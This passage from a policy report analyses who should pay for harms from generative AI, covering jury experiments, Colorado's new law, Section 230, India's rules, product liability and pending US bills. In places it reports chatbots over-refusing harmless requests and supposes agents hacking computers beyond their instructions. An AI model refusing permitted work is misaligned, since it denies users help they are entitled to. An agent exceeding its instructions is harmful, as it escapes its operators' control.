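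Some of the changes behind that figure may be second thoughts unrelated to removing the AI, because no group repeated the task with the AI still available. The experiment also lacked lawyers, evidence and discussion among jurors, and real juries don't begin by assigning fault to software. A company's lawyer could still invite jurors to think of the AI as an independent actor. The experiment suggests that this would sometimes reduce the victim's compensation, even if the judge then told the jury to leave the AI out when dividing fault.

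### Should jurors know who will pay?

In the third phase, the jurors learned how their percentages would determine payments, and a calculator showed the results as they typed. A third saw only comparative negligence and several liability. The rest saw one rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability. The researchers expected some jurors to adjust their findings so that the victim would be paid.

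After the explanation, 10 of the 258 verdicts under a threshold rule crossed the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, which was not told about a threshold, 3 of 131 verdicts crossed one. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone, but together they raised the share of verdicts on the side that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

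The jurors who crossed the threshold for compensation didn't mention the money. One lowered the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49%, which raised the owner's compensation from nothing to $51,000, but otherwise repeated his earlier reasons almost word for word. Another raised the company's fault in the story about the novel from 10% to exactly 51%. His reason was that the company had led the editor to think his files would be safe, which the story never said. A judge reading these reasons would have trouble telling whether a juror had changed his mind about fault or chosen a percentage to get a particular result.

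The test was weak for some rules. Under contributory negligence, a juror has a reason to adjust only if he first gave the victim a small share of the fault, and fewer than a third of the verdicts under that rule fit that description. The jurors also didn't know that the user might be unable to pay, which a real juror could often guess when the user is a restaurant owner and the company is a large software firm. In a 2012 study of real verdicts, Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than 50% of the fault in states with a 51% bar than in states without one. Other differences between the states could explain this, but it suggests that thresholds affect real juries too.

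### A proposal for joint liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception to several liability for generative AI. When two or more parties deployed or used it without reasonable care and together caused one indivisible injury, the victim could collect full damages from any of them. Nevada and Oregon, which normally use several liability, already make a similar exception for some pollution cases. The EU's new product liability directive also makes businesses jointly liable when they are liable for the same damage.

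The proposal would help the author when a juror shifts blame to the editor. With the third juror's percentages in the table above, joint liability raises the author's compensation from $30,000 to $75,000. The researchers accept that it does nothing about the fault this juror shifted to the author. A more direct remedy might be to instruct jurors that whatever the system did counts as the company's conduct, much as an employee's conduct counts as the employer's. The jury would still have to decide whether that conduct was careless.

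One objection is that the exception could burden small developers. A start-up with 1% of the fault could owe nearly the whole loss because a user had no money. The researchers acknowledge this burden but think that stronger reasons to prevent harm would justify it. Another objection is that the exception would also apply to users. If a careless restaurant owner has insurance and the AI company is bankrupt, the owner pays both shares.

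The proposal also covers only unintentional acts, so it excludes the man who requests a fake nude and the fraudster who requests an advertisement. The researchers argue that jurors would be unlikely to blame an innocent company just to get the victim paid. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because its estimate of joint liability's effect ranged from a 6.4-point decrease to a 7.5-point increase.

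### Colorado's rule

Colorado has legislated on how AI developers and the businesses that use their systems share fault. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), it covers technology that influences decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care.

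The part on fault applies only when someone sues for discrimination under state law over such a decision. Suppose a landlord rejects a family because of a tenant-screening score, and a court finds that the score discriminated against them. The court must divide the fault between the landlord and the company that made the tool according to their relative fault. (The statute calls the landlord the "deployer", but he is closer to a "user" in this report.) Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes this as allocation instead of joint and several liability. That is slightly too strong, because the statute creates no joint and several liability but keeps whatever existing law allows.

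A developer is liable under this section only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. If the landlord had bought a tool for predicting repairs and used it to choose tenants, the developer would owe nothing under the section. The section is narrower than product liability law, which covers foreseeable misuse. The statute preserves product liability claims, though, so a plaintiff could still try one.

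Colorado's law excludes a general-purpose chatbot if its acceptable use policy forbids using it for the decisions the law covers and nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for them. The policy can therefore affect people who never agreed to it, but it isn't enough by itself. If a landlord sets up a chatbot to rank applicants, a court could find that the landlord configured it for a covered decision, and the exclusion would not apply.

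The state's attorney general was still writing rules on notices and other parts of the law in late October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The statute's section on fault doesn't depend on those rules. It also doesn't apply to fake nudes, invented accusations or advice about crimes.

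### What contracts can and can't shift

Colorado also limits *indemnities*, which are promises by one party to cover another's losses. A clause is void if it makes a developer or deployer pay for the other's own discrimination. For example, the landlord's supplier can't make him pay for bias that the supplier built into the score. The supplier can still get an indemnity against uses it never intended if it gave him the documentation the law requires. Either of them may buy insurance. Because of the change, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) recommends reviewing AI vendor contracts immediately.

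Colorado already had a similar rule for building work, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5*. A builder generally can't make a subcontractor indemnify it against its own negligence. Legislators expected that making every business responsible for its own actions would lead to better construction and safer workplaces.

Elsewhere, companies have more freedom to move losses onto their users. If joint liability forces the chatbot company to pay the neighbour's $90,000, the ordinary law lets it reclaim the user's $60,000 share from him. A term of service that indemnified the company for the whole claim could let it recover its own $30,000 share too, though courts read such terms narrowly when they cover the company's own carelessness. Neither claim is worth anything if the user is a penniless caretaker, but if the user is an insured electrical firm, the term determines who finally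 pays the $30,000.

None of this reduces what the neighbour can collect, because he never agreed to the terms. If the victim is also a user, the terms may cap her damages or send her to arbitration. Even then, California law doesn't let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury.

A contract between a developer and a separate deployer can also settle in advance who bears a loss, which may be cheaper than having a jury decide. To recover in full, the victim needs at least one of them to be solvent, or both under several liability.

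In some contracts, the company indemnifies the user. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend its commercial customers, and pay any judgment, if a copyright owner sued them over the output of its Copilot assistants. The promise applied only if customers left the product's filters on and didn't try to produce infringing material. Microsoft thus accepted the cost of infringement that originated with its model, but not of infringement that customers deliberately sought. The copyright owner isn't a party to that promise and can still sue Microsoft or the customer.

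## What does each rule lead developers to do?

The rules that decide who pays for a harm also affect how hard companies try to prevent it. The table shows how the three bodies of law treat the company in each of the four cases. It leaves out the user, because the man who orders a fake nude, the fraudster and the criminal are liable under ordinary law whether or not the company is.

| Case | Section 230 (US) | India's rules | Product liability |
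|---|---|---|---|
| The requested image | The company probably has no defence, because its model made the unlawful part. No court has ruled on Grok's pictures. | The company must try to block such pictures, and may have no safe harbour if its model "selects or modifies" them. The duties are in force, but courts haven't decided whether a generator is an intermediary. | The company pays if it left out a reasonable safeguard. American courts haven't settled whether this covers distress. The new EU directive requires a diagnosed illness. |
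| The embellished advertisement | The company has no defence for false claims that its model added. One trial judge has said so, on allegations alone. | The company may have no safe harbour for words its model chose. There is no ruling, and the 2026 duties don't cover text. | The company rarely pays, because this law mostly covers injury and property damage. That is fairly settled. |
| The invented accusation | The company probably has no defence, but the victim must still prove defamation. No company seems to have tested the point in court. | The company may have no safe harbour, because it originated the statement. One provisional ruling supports this. | The company probably doesn't pay. The EU directive excludes loss of reputation, and American courts haven't decided. |
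| The crime after advice | The company probably has no defence for its model's own advice, but the victim must prove that the advice helped cause the crime. | The company may have no safe harbour for the advice. There is no ruling. | The company pays if a design defect helped cause the injury. One trial judge let a similar claim over a suicide go ahead. |

Almost none of these entries are based on an appeals court ruling about a generative model, so companies are mostly acting on guesses about the law.

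### Care, activity and the cheapest way to avoid harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should reduce the total cost of accidents, including what people spend on preventing them. That often means placing the cost on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The economist Steven Shavell later distinguished a company's level of *care* from its level of *activity*. Care is the precautions it takes, such as filters and testing. Activity is how much of the risky thing it does, such as whether it offers an image editor and to how many people.

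Suppose that an image editor will cause expected harm of 100 in a year, and that a safeguard costing 30 would prevent 60 of it. Society gains 30 from the safeguard. Whether the company installs it depends on how much of the harm the company has to pay for:

| Company's share of the harm | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with the safeguard | Does it install the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | No |
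| 40% | 40 | 30 + 16 = 46 | No |
| Everything | 100 | 30 + 40 = 70 | Yes |

The safeguard saves the company money only if the company's share of fault is above 30/60, or 50%. For a company that cares only about its average cost, a 40% chance of paying for everything has the same effect as a certain 40% share. So unsettled law can discourage safeguards just as a small share of fault does.

The middle row assumes that the company still pays 40% of the remaining harm after it installs the safeguard. Under a negligence rule that works perfectly, a company that installed the safeguard would count as careful and owe nothing. It would therefore spend 30 on the safeguard rather than pay 40 in damages. Dividing fault by percentages is thus less damaging when courts can tell whether the company was careful, and more damaging under strict liability or when juries blame the company whatever it did.

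Negligence works less well for controlling activity, meaning whether and how much a company offers a feature. Suppose the image editor is worth 50 to everyone who benefits from it, its safeguard costs 30, and it still causes harm of 40 with the safeguard in place. Society would be better off without it, because the safeguard and the harm total 70. Under negligence the company pays only the 30 and keeps the feature running, while strict liability would make it pay the full 70, so it drops the feature. But if the editor is worth 200 and the company collects only 60 of that, strict liability makes the company withdraw it, even though keeping it would leave society 130 better off.

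This second possibility underlies Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and he doubts that the developer should pay merely because it released a model that teaches well. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they think AI is useful to society. Victims would then have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model.

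For a requested image, the cheapest cost avoider seems to be the user, who only has to refrain from asking, but it is hard to make him pay for the harm. In a 1986 article, Shavell called this the *judgment proof problem*: someone who can't pay for the harm he causes has too little reason to avoid it. If victims find one such user in ten, and he has savings of 20, his expected payment is at most 2, even if the harm is 1,000. The threat of prison can deter a user without savings, but only if the police can identify him. The company may then be the cheapest cost avoider the law can influence, which is a reason to hold it liable along with the user.

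### When protection depends on authorship

A company that keeps Section 230 protection pays nothing, as in the first row of the table above. This gives it a reason to design its system so that other people supply the risky parts of the output. A chatbot could quote web pages instead of summarising them. An advertising tool could arrange the advertiser's own claims without adding any, and ask the fraudster to type the promised return himself.

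Some of these designs would reduce harm. A tool that can't invent an investment licence produces fewer embellished advertisements, and a search summary that quotes its sources has less room to invent a conviction. But this rule gives the company no reason to check whether a quoted page is true, or to refuse a libel that a user dictates. The rule helps the woman in a requested image more, because no source or user can supply the altered body. A company that makes such pictures can't easily regain its legal protection by redesigning the tool, so it has to stop making them or risk being sued.

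These effects are all predictions. Many chatbots already retrieve and cite web pages, but the need for accurate, up-to-date information is enough to explain that, and no AI company seems to have said that it redesigned a model to keep Section 230 protection.

There is better evidence of what happens when a service loses protection. In March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, a law that removed Section 230 protection from services that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Within days the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section, saying it couldn't take the risk. Most of the ads were lawful, but Craigslist removed them all because it couldn't cheaply separate out the dangerous ones. An AI company might likewise drop a feature that earns it little, such as editing photographs of real people.

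### What India's conditions encourage

India's conditions reward companies for measures officials can see, such as labels, identifiers, records and fast removal. Labels are inexpensive and help people who might mistake a fake for a real recording, but they do little for a woman depicted in an image that a user requested. Records of users' requests help her more, but keeping them means storing more information about everyone else.

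The short deadlines also encourage companies to remove too much. Imagine that leaving an unlawful picture online costs a company 500, through claims and the risk of losing its safe harbour, while wrongly removing a lawful one costs it 5 in annoyed users. If *p* is the probability that the picture is unlawful, removal is cheaper when

500*p* > 5(1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above about 1%. A company with two hours to decide can't investigate much, so it will often remove the picture on a very weak complaint.

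In 2011 the researcher Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed removal requests to seven online companies in India, and six of them removed more than the law required. His sample was small, and he ran the test before the *Shreya Singhal* ruling eased some of the pressure on companies to remove content. The new deadlines for complaints may restore part of that pressure, but whether they have done so since February 2026 is not yet known.

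X's response to the Grok scandal shows what a company does under pressure from several governments at once. Indian officials said in January 2026 that X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, which fits a system that rewards removal. The changes to Grok itself are harder to attribute to India. X introduced the paywall six days after the ministry's letter. It announced the ban on undressing real people a week later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. Ashley St. Clair sued around the time X announced the ban, so her suit can't have prompted the paywall.

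Being blocked in a country costs a company money immediately, while a lawsuit may cost it money years later. The restrictions were also partial. X explained the paywall partly as a way to hold abusers accountable, which follows from the pen argument, and Grok's separate app kept producing sexual pictures. xAI had a stronger reason to fix what governments could see on X than what users made in private.

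### What product liability encourages

Under product liability, a company can lose a lawsuit because a safer design was available, so it has a reason to look for one. This encourages companies to test models before release, make them refuse harmful requests and check users' ages. The best evidence that companies respond comes from teenagers' use of chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, five months after Judge Conway let Megan Garcia's design claims go forward.

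Those dates suggest that lawsuits mattered, but other events in the same weeks may have mattered too. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, California passed a law on them in October, and newspapers were covering the deaths throughout. Garcia's lawsuit also came a year before Character.AI acted. Liability was probably one of several causes, and nobody can say how much it contributed.

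The main argument against product liability is the prediction that chatbots will refuse too many requests. People rarely sue when a chatbot refuses to help them, so the company may ignore part of the cost of refusing. In the worked example, suppose that the safeguard also blocks harmless requests worth 50 to users. It then costs society 80 and prevents only 60 of harm. A company that pays for all the harm still installs it, because doing so lowers the company's own costs from 100 to 70. Competition limits the problem only if frustrated users can switch to a rival that will help them.

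Developers' models were refusing harmless requests before anyone brought these suits. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models with harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and Meta's Llama 2 refused many of them. So the fact that models over-refuse doesn't show that liability causes it. Showing that would require comparing the same model's refusals before and after a change in its developer's legal risk, which nobody seems to have done.

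Product liability might also discourage developers from releasing open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once a developer publishes the parameters, it loses control of the model, and, as Ramakrishnan explains, people with modest skills can then train the safeguards away. If courts hold developers liable for foreseeable misuse, a company that releases an open model takes on a risk it can no longer manage.

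The developer also gets few of the benefits of an open release. Independent researchers need access to parameters for some kinds of safety research, and open models let smaller companies compete. Even a careful developer often can't find out in advance everything that others could make its model do, so the legally safest choice may be not to publish at all. This too is a prediction, and companies would have many commercial reasons to keep their models closed even without any risk of lawsuits.

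### Insurance

An insurer can pass on these incentives by charging less to companies with better safeguards, as it does for buildings with sprinklers. Some insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from certain policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The broadest excludes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and a category that includes defamation. These exclusions are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many policies contain them.

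The exclusions matter less to the largest developers, which can pay many claims themselves, than to the shops and professional firms that use their models. An electrical firm that follows dangerous wiring instructions from a chatbot may find that its insurance no longer covers the resulting fire, which gives it a stronger reason to check the instructions. But if the loss is larger than everything the firm owns, the victim, like the penniless caretaker's neighbour, needs someone else to pay.

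### When both the developer and the user can prevent a mistake

With fake nudes and fraud, the user wants the harm, which is unusual. Often nobody wants it, and both the developer and the user could have prevented it, the developer by building a more reliable system and the user by checking the answer. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyzes how each behaves depending on who pays for the harm.

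In their model, an expert such as a doctor or an architect asks an AI system whether to take a risky step. The step is worth *V* to the expert, but with probability *q* the circumstances are bad and the step causes harm *H* to a third party. With probability *ρ* the system is reliable and gives the right answer. Otherwise it is hallucinating and its answer is a coin toss. Overall, it is right with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2. For a cost of *k*, the expert can check the answer, which exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. An expert whose advice goes wrong also suffers a reputational loss of *d*. The developer can spend money to raise *ρ*, but customers can't see how much it has spent.

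If the expert pays for the harm, she checks exactly as often as she should, because she bears all the consequences. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it won't have to pay for mistakes and customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see.

If the developer pays, it improves the system until the next step costs as much as the harm it would prevent. One extra unit of *ρ* prevents a wrong answer half the time, and a wrong answer does harm when the circumstances are bad, so the saving is *qH*/2. But the expert may stop checking and take more risks. If she checks, the developer's saving falls to (1 − *m*)*qH*/2, because she would have caught many of the mistakes anyway. With *q* = 0.3, *H* = 20 and *m* = 0.8, the saving falls from 3 to 0.6, so a user who is good at checking can end up with a less reliable system.

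De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the choice with those values and *V* = 4, *d* = 4 and *k* = 0.2. Putting them into the model's formulas gives these results, where the benefit is what the two parties gain after all harm and costs:

| Reliability before the developer spends anything | Benefit if the expert pays | Benefit if the developer pays | Reliability if the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
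| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.19 | 89% |

The two rules work about equally well when the system starts at 65%. Below that, the expert's checking is worth more than the developer's improvements, and above it the reverse is true. The exact figure depends on the chosen values, but the pattern holds more generally, so the best rule may change as models improve. If nobody has to pay, the expert is reckless and the developer neglects to improve the system.

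Compromises have problems too. If the developer pays only when the expert has checked the output, she checks too often. If courts can't see what she found, she may even check only to shift the liability, then go ahead despite finding a hallucination. If the two split the cost by percentage, giving the expert a larger share improves her checking but reduces what the developer spends.

One result relevant to regulation is that if customers could see how reliable the system is, they would pay more for a better one, and making the expert pay for harm would then give both parties the right incentives. Published, trustworthy tests might therefore give developers some of the incentives that liability would. This assumes that the expert can pay. De Chiara and colleagues cite Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005), who found that when users can't, it may be better to make manufacturers cover the shortfall.

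The model fits a careless doctor much better than it fits the four cases. A man who requests a fake nude will be pleased with the picture when he checks it, so encouraging him to check achieves nothing. Someone who reads an invented accusation may harm the victim without doing anything further that would make her liable in court. In both cases the user's checking can't replace the developer's effort, which strengthens the argument for making the developer pay.

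### Bills that would make developers pay

Several proposed US laws would shift responsibility for AI harms, some toward developers and others toward users. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, and Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes it as not yet enacted. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

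The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products. A developer would be strictly liable for a system that is defective and unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and could also be liable for careless design and inadequate warnings. Harm includes damage to reputation and highly offensive emotional distress, so the bill could help the woman in a requested image, and perhaps the man in an invented accusation. Companies could still raise free-speech defences, and could argue about whether Section 230 applies, since the bill's liability sections don't mention it.

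The bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for personal purposes, so the term covers ordinary users. A deployer who causes harm by intentionally misusing the system, contrary to its intended use, is liable as if they were the developer. A use that the developer intended can't count as misuse, and if the developer hasn't specified an intended use, a court infers one from how the company marketed the system. Developers would therefore have a reason to publish narrow lists of intended uses. These would make it easier to hold users liable too, though developers could still be liable for foreseeable misuse.

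When both contributed, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The wording is confusing, because joint liability normally makes each party liable for the whole harm. If courts read it as limiting each party to its own portion, a developer with a 40% share could again fall in the middle row of the first worked example. The bill also bars developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, which would undo some of the terms that now shift losses to deployers and users.

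According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill prescribes no particular safety steps but gives developers an incentive to design and deploy their products safely. The committee's section-by-section account says the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. That could compensate people harmed by Grok's pictures from January 2026, but it cannot change how careful the company was before then. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That objection is strongest against the bill's strict liability provision, for the reasons Ramakrishnan gives.

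The SAFE AI Act comes closest to distinguishing between user-instructed and model-originated content. Among other things, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Act as a discussion draft, so nobody has formally introduced it.

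Much would depend on whose intention counts. If the *user* must not have intended the action, the draft covers an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer on its own initiative, but not a fake nude that someone ordered. Developers would then have a strong reason to keep agents within their instructions, but no new reason to refuse harmful instructions. If the *developer* must not have intended the action, the draft might cover the fake nude as well, but a company that deliberately allowed such pictures would oddly be better placed than one whose filter failed.

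Other proposals focus on agents. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that agents cause (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. A bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Under that bill, a developer could avoid liability by putting reasonable limits on its model's hacking abilities. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

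Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers and change Section 230, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has written model bills for the states. It complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or repair the AI model. Its product liability bill would spread responsibility across developers, distributors and deployers, except those whose contribution was too remote.

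### Proposals that would protect developers

The White House has taken positions that seem to conflict. In its March 2026 legislative recommendations, it asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc). The two positions are compatible if developers answer for what their models do and users for what they do with them, but generating an image at a user's request fits both categories. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes a researcher at a Washington think tank who says it is still unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

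Congress hasn't enacted the March recommendation. If it did, and courts read "penalising" to include damages, a developer would pay no damages for most images that users request. It would have no financial reason to install the safeguard that costs 30 and prevents 60, except to protect its reputation or satisfy regulators abroad. Victims could sue only the users.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, offers narrower protection. It would shield developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients, if the developer publishes information about the model's abilities and limitations. This fits De Chiara and colleagues' result fairly well, because the professional can check the answer, usually has insurance, and would know more about the system's reliability. The bill's weak point is that the published information may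 not let customers compare models. Congress has not enacted this bill either.

Texas already has a limited rule of this kind, in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. The law bans developing or distributing AI systems with certain harmful intentions, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if somebody else used its system in a prohibited way. It has another if it discovered the violation through its own testing, such as red teaming, and otherwise follows a recognised framework for managing risk. The second defence partly addresses the concern that liability discourages companies from studying misuse, because it gives some protection to developers who look for problems. It does not protect them from private suits by victims, where the same test results could still be evidence of what the company knew.
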